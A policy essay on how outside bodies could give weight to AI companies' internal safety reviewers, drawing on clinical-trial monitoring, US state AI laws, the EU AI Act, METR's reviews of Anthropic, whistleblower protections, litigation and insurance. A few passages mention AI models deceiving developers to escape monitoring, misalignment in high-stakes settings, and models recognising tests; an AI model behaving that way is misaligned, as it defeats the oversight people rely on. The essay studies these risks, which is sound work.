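New York's RAISE Act adds a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the Act, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might be able to require developers to report the advice they reject, though developers would probably dispute whether the Act allows this. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office can enforce some provisions and the attorney general can enforce others.

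Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. The definition quoted by IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. It does not cover an executive rejecting safety advice. A drug company must report evidence that its product may be causing serious harm even if it disputes the link, whereas an AI developer can wait until something has clearly gone wrong.

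Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) say the law sets standards for auditors' expertise and bars financial conflicts of interest. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

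Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In the example, the model would have been on sale for nine months before the audit requirement started.

For a release after that date, an auditor checking whether the company had followed its framework would probably ask for the review body's report and find the rejected advice. The auditor might then conclude that the company had complied, because it had sought advice and the right person had made the decision. Still, an executive might hesitate to reject a clear written warning that an outsider would read within a year or so. FDA's ability to read a monitoring committee's records after a trial has a similar effect on drug companies.

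### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one accepted way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Under the code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. In it, the developer has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what could make that conclusion wrong, and how it decided to go ahead. This requirement is the closest AI equivalent to the Dutch rule on rejected advice in clinical trials, which is stricter because the sponsor has to send the advice too. An honest account of the decision in the example would surely mention the reviewers' objection, but the code doesn't specifically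 require developers to report internal dissent, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the launch.

If the AI Office became suspicious, it could investigate. Under *Article 91*, published by the European Commission, the Commission can request documents from a developer, which could include the review body's advice. It can also seek access to the model itself, and developers who refuse face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

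The strongest power is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, under which the Commission "may request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the fine could be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

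The Commission would probably act much more slowly than FDA, which can stop a trial with a telephone call. Before requesting new safeguards against a large-scale risk, the Commission has to evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem during these talks, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding, according to Lawfare. This could be a good outcome, but the model might stay on the market during the talks. A withdrawal would also apply only in the EU, so people elsewhere could keep using the model.

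The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to know how readily it will do so. Overriding a review body would not be an offence in itself, but the rejected advice would be evidence that the developer knew about a serious risk and had not dealt with it.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI faces an additional constraint because it began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The original non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. State attorneys general oversee charities, so those of Delaware and California could have challenged the change, but they let it proceed on conditions.

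The most important condition for reviewers is in the Delaware attorney general's statement, which gives the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board power to stop the release of a new product (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). This suggests that the committee doesn't need the other directors to agree, a point OpenAI's 2024 announcement left unclear.

Two other conditions make the committee more independent. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. The agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If the committee blocked a release, the directors could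 not properly object that the company would lose billions in sales. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought OpenAI's earlier restructuring plans, welcomed this as a "critical foundational requirement".

These conditions give the committee a strong power, but it may not know when to use it, because nobody has to send it the Safety Advisory Group's advice unless it asks. The attorneys general may know even less. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, which would cover a plan to abolish the committee but probably not a decision to ignore the advisory group.

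Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. It isn't clear who made OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, so that decision doesn't show whether the non-profit has since done so. An unused power can still influence executives, but only if they believe the committee would use it.

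### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have:

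- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find

The companies later agreed to deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They also "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

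If the company in the example had signed and followed the accord, its directors would have a good chance of learning about the weak safeguards. The committee is supposed to receive reports from the staff running the controls and from the auditors, so the chief executive would no longer be the directors' main source of information. Because the committee is also responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed, it might question a release that had gone ahead with a known weakness. But the accord focuses on whether controls work, and doesn't seem to require anyone to report that advice was rejected.

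The government has no formal way to punish a company that breaks the accord. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company might still worry about embarrassing a president who could make its business difficult in other ways, but that pressure would last only as long as he stayed interested.

The companies also choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and might gain business from strict rules. Illinois will have standards for auditors' expertise and financial independence from 2028, but under the accord, they need only be independent.

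### What METR could and couldn't do at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outside reviewer can achieve without the power to enforce its conclusions. METR checks Anthropic's argument that its models pose little risk of catastrophe and publishes its opinion.

In one early case, the criticism led to changes. METR reviewed the part on AI automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. METR (2026) then published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what had changed and why, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

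The October 2026 review was more critical. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They had much less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

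An internal reviewer might tell a chief executive this in private, but here anyone could read it. METR published the review with Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, but a company with more to hide could have used the veto. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

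METR got more access for its next assessment but could publish less of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material.

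Like a trial sponsor without unblinded data, readers of the November assessment have to decide whether to trust people who have seen more evidence than they have. Anthropic has all the evidence, so it can dispute METR's findings in detail, and it didn't need METR's agreement to keep using its models.

In the example, a reviewer like METR would learn of the override only if the company showed it the internal advice. The reviewer could then say publicly that it agreed with the company's own reviewers, if its contract allowed. That would embarrass the company and give regulators a reason to ask questions, but the model would stay on sale unless somebody else acted.

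### Employees who report an override

Most outside bodies wouldn't learn of the override automatically, so their involvement depends largely on whether employees can safely tell them. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include members of a review body. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but they don't have to show that the company broke the law, which matters because the chief executive in the example probably didn't break it. Steptoe notes that employees who suffer retaliation can sue.

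Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A reviewer who used the channel in March could therefore be fairly sure that the board would hear about the concern by summer, even if the chief executive didn't want it to. That would be too late to prevent the launch, but the board could still withdraw the model.

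SB 53's protection has large gaps. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so an outside tester who sees a warning rejected may have no protection under it. Engineers without a safety role must rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also does not protect employees who go to a newspaper, which is how several of the known disputes became public.

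Other jurisdictions are adding reporting channels. Illinois's law provides for confidential reporting and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and these duties start in January 2027. In New York, members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents, according to IRMI, though overriding a safety reviewer's recommendation doesn't count as one. The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

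OpenAI's history shows why such laws are useful. In May 2024 journalists revealed that it had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described Microsoft's unreviewed Bing test, was among those who refused. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's contracts had illegally discouraged staff from contacting the authorities. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making disclosures the law protects.

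### Lawsuits by people who are harmed

If the model in the example helped someone make a weapon, the victims could sue the developer for negligence. As in a clinical trial, the rejected advice would be most useful to them in proving that the company acted unreasonably. In California, rejecting the advice might also expose the company to punitive damages, which a jury can award when a senior manager knowingly disregarded people's safety.

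A current case already relies on this kind of argument. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI hurried its safety tests of GPT-4o to launch before Google, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and says he used it in ways its terms prohibited. No court has yet established whether Altman overruled anyone. But the allegation shows what lawyers look for, and any executive who rejects a written warning can expect it to appear in a similar complaint.

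Judges have let such claims proceed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible.

Victims of a biological attack would have a harder time proving causation. The attacker's crime would come between the company's decision and the harm, and the company would argue that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. The victims could answer that the review body had predicted this kind of misuse. A bigger problem is that a disaster as large as those OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers could bankrupt the developer long before it had compensated everyone. Lawsuits therefore probably deter companies less from risking a catastrophe, relative to the damage it would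 do, than from harming individual users.

### What directors have to watch

Shareholders can sue a company's directors for failing to oversee it. Many large AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where courts have developed directors' duty of oversight since the Caremark decision of 1996. Directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Directors usually win these cases because shareholders have to show bad faith, and carelessness isn't enough.

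Two decisions from 2019 suggest how the duty might apply to AI. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received worrying test results for years, but the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed. In the other case, directors of Clovis Oncology allegedly ignored signs that managers were reporting better results for a lung cancer drug than the clinical trial's protocol allowed. A judge let that claim proceed too. Each case involved the product its company depended on most.

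An AI company's board would therefore be wise to have a way of hearing from its safety reviewers. If the directors in the example had learned of the override and done nothing, shareholders might argue that they had consciously ignored a warning. But the directors would have a good defence, because Delaware judges enforce this duty mainly when a company has broken the law and are reluctant to punish directors for letting managers take a legal business risk. SB 53 makes the duty more useful to reviewers when a release breaks the company's own framework, because that is now illegal.

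Few people can bring such a suit, and most would have little reason to before a disaster. Shareholders of a private AI company may be its employees or business partners, who profit when a popular model comes out early. They also need evidence, and although Delaware lets shareholders inspect company records, since 2025 it has mostly limited them to formal documents such as board minutes and the papers that directors received. Those papers would normally include a review body's advice if it reached the board, but might not if it went only to the chief executive.

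## What would give AI safety reviewers similar weight?

The Californian developer could release its model against its reviewers' advice because most outsiders would never hear about the override, and those who did could do little. Five changes might help. A law could require the company to send a regulator written reasons for any override, or allow the regulator to pause the release. The release could also require approval from a second independent body. Courts could treat an ignored warning as evidence of negligence, and insurers or major customers could set their own conditions. Some of these changes would mainly help outsiders discover an override, while others would add consequences once they had, so no single one is likely to be enough.

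### When an override pays

A simple model shows why. It is illustrative, with made-up numbers, and real executives don't decide this mechanically. Leadership overrides its reviewers when

*G* > *H* + *qS*

G is what the company gains by going ahead, H is the harm it expects to bear itself, q is the chance that an authority learns of the override and acts, and S is what the company loses if that happens.

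Suppose G is 100 and H is 20. Going ahead leaves the company 80 better off if it has no authority to fear, so qS must exceed 80 to deter it.

| Loss if an authority acts (S) | Chance of action needed to deter (q) |
|---|---|
| 1 | No chance is high enough |
| 100 | Above 0.80 |
| 500 | Above 0.16 |
| 2,000 | Above 0.04 |

With S at 500, an authority that caught one override in five would deter the company, but one that caught one in ten would not. With S at 1, even an authority that punished every override would not deter it. The chance of detection and the size of the punishment therefore both have to be substantial.

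If S is measured in millions of dollars, California's maximum penalty for a single violation is 1. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with revenue of $20 billion would be 600, which deters if q is above about 0.13. But a company may gain far more than the estimated $100 million by releasing a leading model. If the gain were $2 billion, even a certain fine of $600 million wouldn't deter it.

H covers only the company's share of the harm, so a disaster that mostly hurts other people barely affects the calculation. H is also leadership's estimate, which the reviewers may be disputing. If they persuade the chief executive that H is 150, their recommendation will prevail without outside help. An executive who thinks the danger is small will probably also expect no authority to act, so penalties are least effective on overconfident executives, who may be the most dangerous.

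The model may also explain why drug companies so rarely refuse advice to stop for harm. The trial's final results will probably reveal the deaths, which makes q high. More importantly, G is small, because a company can't expect to sell a drug that kills patients. But an AI model that could help a terrorist may still be very useful to everybody else, so the developer can make a lot of money from it even if the reviewers are right.

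### Written reasons for a regulator

A law could require a developer to send a regulator its reviewers' advice, and leadership's reasons for rejecting it, before the release. This would work like the Dutch rule for clinical trials and would mainly raise q. Few people seem to have proposed exactly this for AI. The closest well-known proposal is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. That would still depend on a worried employee coming forward, whereas a reporting duty would fall on the company.

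The US government already imposes a similar duty on itself. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises the Secretary of Energy on about 100 facilities, many of which handle plutonium, radioactive waste or explosives for the nuclear weapons programme. It can't make rules or impose penalties. But according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the 1988 law that created the board contains provisions meant to stop the department from easily dismissing its advice. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* sets out the steps:

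1. The board sends the Secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It sends the final recommendation, publishes it and invites comments from the public.
3. The Secretary has 45 days, which the board can extend to 90, to accept or reject each part in writing. The Secretary must publish this response.
4. If the Secretary rejects anything, the board must either reaffirm its recommendation or revise it.
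5. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to committees of Congress.

The Secretary can still refuse, but has to do so twice and explain the second refusal to the committees that control the department's budget. When the board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the President decides instead. Classified information is exempt from publication, so a similar rule for AI could exempt information about how to misuse a model.

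The department apparently went three decades without rejecting a recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The first rejection came in September 2019, according to Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group. The board had recommended stronger protection against accidents that could kill workers at a South Carolina site that handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. The department's own calculations for some accidents gave doses above 6,000 rem, when a few hundred received quickly can be fatal. After a briefing that October, the board replied that the department had not disputed its technical analysis, and reaffirmed the recommendation. The department published its final decision and reasons in the Federal Register (2020) on 11 June 2020, exactly a year after the board had issued its advice.

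So the procedure forces an answer, but a year would be far too long for an AI company that releases several models in that time. Carrying out an accepted recommendation can also be slow. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that its plan for carrying out a 2020 recommendation on safety rules had 17 milestones. The department had completed 11 by October 2024, and three of the plan's deliverables were later delayed.

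A more serious weakness is that the department has to respond only to formal recommendations, and the board can lose the power to make them. The board is supposed to have five members and needs three for a quorum, which it lost in January 2025. GAO warned that after a year without a quorum, the board could offer only informal advice. In October 2025 the White House said it was interviewing candidates, according to The Spokesman-Review, but by July 2026 the board had only one member, Patricia Lee.

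The law also promises the board "prompt and unfettered access" to information. In an April letter, Lee (2026) complained that in four months the department had supplied only one of five items the board raised with Congress in January. In July, Lee (2026) told Congress that the department had explicitly denied eight requests for access. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board could not get unredacted reports from top officials or schedules of highly hazardous activities. As a result, the board couldn't evaluate the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity at a plant in Texas, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* (2026). The department's own report describes a better year in 2025, when it gave the board more than 3,000 documents.

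An AI company could weaken its reviewers in the same way, by leaving seats empty or withholding test results. A law requiring reasons for every override would also need to guarantee that the review body exists and can see the evidence.

### Refusing in public

Responses to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, show how often agencies refuse advice even when they must explain why. *Title 49, § 1135* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to say in writing within 90 days whether the department will adopt each recommendation fully, partly or not at all, and to give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB publishes the responses in a free online database. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

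According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the NTSB closed 113 recommendations in 2025 because it was satisfied with the outcome and 12 because it had given up on getting an acceptable one. That is a success rate of 90 per cent. For the transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard, the figures were 36 and 7, or 84 per cent.

Both rates overstate compliance because they leave out recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025, the NTSB considered those agencies' responses to another 197 open recommendations unacceptable. Sixty of these were addressed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and 62 to the road safety agency. Recipients outside this group, such as companies and state governments, did better on closed recommendations, with 77 successes out of 82. The 90-day rule doesn't apply to them, so a duty to answer may not be what persuades recipients to comply,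 though the recommendations to companies and state governments may also have been easier to carry out.

InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, a longer analysis of recommendations to the FAA since 2000, is less encouraging. For nearly a quarter of them, the NTSB had either closed the recommendation with the FAA's response marked unacceptable or replaced it with a new one after another crash.

After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB's recommendations met a mixed response. The Secretary immediately acted on the urgent recommendations it issued that March. The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 with 50 more recommendations, but six months later it complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the problems. Advice is probably easier to follow when it deals with an obvious danger and needs only a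 quick order than when it calls for years of new rules and equipment. Advice to delay an AI release also needs only a quick order, though the delay may be expensive.

A company could satisfy a duty to give reasons by having its lawyers write a few bland paragraphs for every override. The NTSB's long list of unresolved refusals suggests that recipients can get used to the embarrassment of refusing. Still, outsiders can count those refusals and read the reasons, which nobody can do for clinical trials. A regulator with the power to act could also compare a company's reasons with the reviewers' original advice, if the law required the company to send both.

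### Deciding when to ask

FDA often asks advisory committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. These committees advise FDA, whereas monitoring committees watch a trial for its sponsor. Advisory committees usually meet in public and generally vote. FDA doesn't have to follow their advice, but anyone can see when it doesn't.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA later did.

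| Committee's vote | FDA acted as advised | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All votes counted | 262 of 298 | 88% |
| Safety measures for drugs already on sale | 23 of 26 | 88% |
| For approving a new drug, by November 2022 | 142 of 147 | 97% |
| Against approving a new drug, after one year | 58 of 66 | 88% |
| Against approving a new drug, by November 2022 | 40 of 60 | 67% |

*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, which covers a shorter period, found a similar overall rate, with FDA acting as advised after 75 of 88 meetings (85 per cent).

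Over the long run, FDA was less likely to follow a negative committee vote than a positive one. Companies may have produced better evidence before many of the later approvals, so these weren't really overrides, but FDA seldom asked the committee to review that evidence. In all three disagreements about safety measures, FDA declined to take a step its advisers wanted, such as warning against injecting steroids near the spine or changing the dosage instructions for acetaminophen, a common painkiller.

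The 88 per cent doesn't show that the committees changed FDA's mind in most cases. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have predicted what FDA was going to do, or that FDA may have organised committees to favour the decision it wanted. FDA also chooses when to consult them. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of this research, suggests that FDA avoids going back to its advisers before a controversial reversal.

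If an AI company could choose which models its reviewers assessed, it might therefore follow their advice every time and still release dangerous models. OpenAI's advisory group "may" check a model before release, which allows this. Any rule about overriding reviewers' advice should specify which releases need a review, so that a company can't avoid the rule by not requesting one.

### A power to pause

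The FDA can use a clinical hold to stop a dangerous trial while it investigates. An AI regulator could similarly order a developer to postpone a release, or to withdraw a model already on sale, until the developer had answered the safety concern.

Researchers and legislators have proposed powers of this kind. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, discussed giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers and requiring licences to deploy the most capable models. *Safe before sale*, a 2023 report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, used FDA as a model. In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban the deployment of advanced AI systems whose developers had not taken part in a federal testing programme.

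A pause punishes a company mainly by taking away what it hoped to gain. In the illustrative model, losing the whole gain makes S equal to 100, which deters an override only if q is above 0.80. The power to pause would therefore be much stronger if the regulator heard about the override in advance. If a company had to send in the rejected advice and then wait 14 days before releasing the model, the regulator would have time to act before the company earned anything or anyone was hurt.

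Critics can reasonably ask whether a new regulator would understand the evidence better than the company. If it didn't, it might approve everything, or delay useful models because nobody blames an official for benefits people never received. A long delay could also help a less careful competitor.

One answer is to let the regulator pause a release only when the company's own reviewers have objected. Those reviewers have already done most of the technical work, and the regulator would have to judge a small number of disputes instead of every new model. The regulator wouldn't need to be very large. The nuclear safety board has had about 110 staff, roughly 65 per cent of them in its technical office, and places inspectors permanently at five sites. A pause could also expire after a few weeks unless the regulator published reasons for extending it. But requiring an internal objection would give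 executives a strong reason to keep their reviewers from objecting in writing, so the regulator should probably also be able to act on reports from staff and outside testers.

### Approval by a second body

A company could also require someone other than the chief executive to approve any release that its reviewers oppose. The model would stay unreleased without that approval, so the safeguard would not depend on outsiders detecting that the company had overridden its reviewers.

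Few companies come close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers and found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. Nine scored 10 per cent or less on this measure, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over releases. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored highest. Naver did so because its board or risk management committee makes the final decision. Anthropic was the only developer with a clear oversight body outside its board.

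*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a stronger version for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. An act of Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the authority to permit or forbid the project's most important decisions. A simple majority could approve low-risk, reversible decisions, but more consequential or irreversible ones would need a supermajority. A private developer could similarly require a larger majority to publish a model's weights than to offer the model through a website.

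Such a board might be slow and might make executives feel less responsible, because a chief executive who releases a model with the board's approval can say that independent experts agreed instead of having to defend the decision alone. The people who appoint the board could also choose members who rarely say no.

The delay needn't be long. In ALLHAT, the second opinion and the sponsor's decision together took 18 days. Unlike ALLHAT's sponsor, an AI company should have to name its second body in advance, since otherwise it could look for experts who already agreed with it. The reviewers should also be able to present their objections to the second body themselves, so that it doesn't depend on the chief executive's summary.

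### Making an ignored warning costly in court

Victims can already use a rejected warning to argue that a company was negligent. A legislature could strengthen that argument by letting courts presume negligence when a developer releases a model against its reviewers' written advice and the harm they predicted happens. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that its decision was reasonable. Victims would no longer have to show what the executives should have known, but they would still have to prove that the model caused their injury.

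A disaster could cause more damage than the company responsible could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes strict liability for some harms from advanced AI, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. He would also allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A company that can't pay for a catastrophe could then still pay for having risked one. In the illustrative model, this raises S in the cases likely to reach court.

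If courts treat ignored warnings as evidence of negligence, a careful company that appoints reviewers could create evidence against itself, while a careless company without reviewers would not. Reviewers might also soften their advice to avoid creating such evidence. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring large developers to have a review body and letting courts treat the lack of one as evidence of negligence too. They could also give some legal protection to companies that followed their reviewers' advice. That protection would have to be limited, because a company could otherwise appoint undemanding reviewers and use their approval as a defence.

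Courts are also slow, and a lawsuit requires a victim. Liability would probably do more to prevent frequent harms, such as dangerous advice to individual users, than to prevent a single disaster that the chief executive doesn't expect.

### Insurers and large customers

An insurer could refuse to cover harm from a model released over its reviewers' objections, or charge more for the coverage. A bank or government department could contractually require the developer to disclose unresolved objections. Neither would need a new law, and the company would face consequences before anyone was hurt.

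In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout draws on the nuclear power industry to argue that frontier developers should have strict but limited liability for catastrophic accidents and be required to insure against it. Insurers would then have a reason to check the developers' precautions. In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang propose combining insurance with safety standards and independent audits. They work for a company that sells AI insurance, so they would benefit if their proposal were adopted.

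Insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe that most worries safety reviewers, so insurers may prefer not to cover that risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. A rich developer could also go without insurance.

Mandatory cover would prevent that, if enough insurers were willing to sell it. Even an exclusion raises H, because it leaves the company to pay for its own accidents. But this works only up to the value of the company, since other people bear any loss beyond that, whether or not anyone has insured it.

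Customers may be even less reliable. A business that wants the newest model has little reason to refuse it because of a danger to strangers, particularly if its competitors will use it. A government is better placed because it buys a lot and has to deal with any disaster. But it may want a powerful model badly enough to overlook a reviewer's objection, and it could use its purchasing power to ask for fewer safeguards.

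### How far the comparison with trials holds

All five options assume that AI reviewers' advice deserves weight similar to a monitoring committee's. There are several reasons to doubt this.

AI reviewers often have no agreed stopping boundary, so a chief executive can more plausibly call their objection a matter of opinion. Trial monitoring committees don't have to obey their boundaries, which narrows the difference, but they can at least compare their judgement with a number. AI developers could do more to give their reviewers a number too, for example by stating before testing how many hours of expert effort a safeguard must withstand.

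AI tests often lack a control group, too. When testers find that an AI model gives useful answers about a dangerous virus, they still don't know how much more it helps than a search engine would. Some experiments do make this comparison. In January 2024 OpenAI published one in which it randomly assigned 100 biology experts and students to plan parts of a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. Even a clear difference would have been in the quality of written plans, not in the number of attacks, which no ethical experiment could measure.

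A monitoring committee counts events that have already happened to trial participants. AI reviewers often have to predict what someone they don't know might do with a model next year, and some of those predictions will inevitably turn out wrong. A sensible executive should therefore give less weight to a single worried forecast than to 56 deaths in one trial group against 22 in the other.

The people at risk also differ. Trial participants have agreed to take part, and their doctors can contact them and stop the treatment. An AI model's victims may never have used it, and a company can't withdraw weights that others have already copied. These differences make the reviewers' evidence harder to collect, but they strengthen the case for giving power to outsiders, because neither the victims nor the company's customers can do much to prevent the harm. Weaker evidence justifies letting somebody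 question the reviewers' advice, but not leaving that entirely to the people who profit from the release.

Regulators' inexperience is probably a temporary problem, though it may last for years. The FDA had decades of drug applications to learn from, and it can compare a new heart drug with dozens of old ones. An AI regulator would have to judge abilities that no earlier model had, using tests the model may recognise as tests. It would also need access to the company's evidence and enough money to compete with the company for staff.

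### Advice or a veto

If outside powers are slow and uncertain, a company could instead give its reviewers the final decision, but there is a reasonable case against this. Safety reviewers see one part of the problem, while a chief executive also has to consider what users would lose from a delay and whether a less careful competitor would take the company's place. Reviewers will get the blame if a model they approved does harm, but hardly any for holding back a useful one, so they may be too cautious. It also helps to have one person clearly responsible. If reviewers made the decision and something went wrong, the chief executive could say that safety was their job.

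Advisers can also be wrong, as CTI's committee may have been about pacritinib. And experts are not always more careful than managers, as the end of MOXCON showed.

A veto would also change who becomes a reviewer, because executives who have to obey a group will take much more interest in choosing its members and may prefer people who seldom object. Advisers without a veto can sometimes speak more freely, and they can still resign. In 2022, the AI ethics board of Axon, the company that makes Taser stun guns, voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of Taser-armed drones. A few weeks later, in June, Axon announced that it was developing such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. The resignations had more effect than the vote, but members could resign only once, and Axon lost most of its advisers.

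The case for a veto is that a chief executive may gain enormously from a release while most of the harm would fall on other people. In the illustrative model, fines and lawsuits fail to correct this when G is large enough, even if the regulator is honest. They also fail when the executive is sure that nothing will go wrong. A veto still works in both cases because it doesn't depend on the executive's calculation. It is most valuable when the company can't undo the decision, as when it publishes a model's weights.

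A temporary veto would keep much of this benefit with fewer of the drawbacks. The reviewers could block a release for a few weeks. After that, the release could go ahead only if an independent body approved it and the company had sent its reasons to a regulator. The proposal for a centralised project has a similar rule for pauses. Any member of staff who feared an imminent and extreme danger could trigger a short halt, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. The technical team would have to present its safety argument to the board before training resumed.

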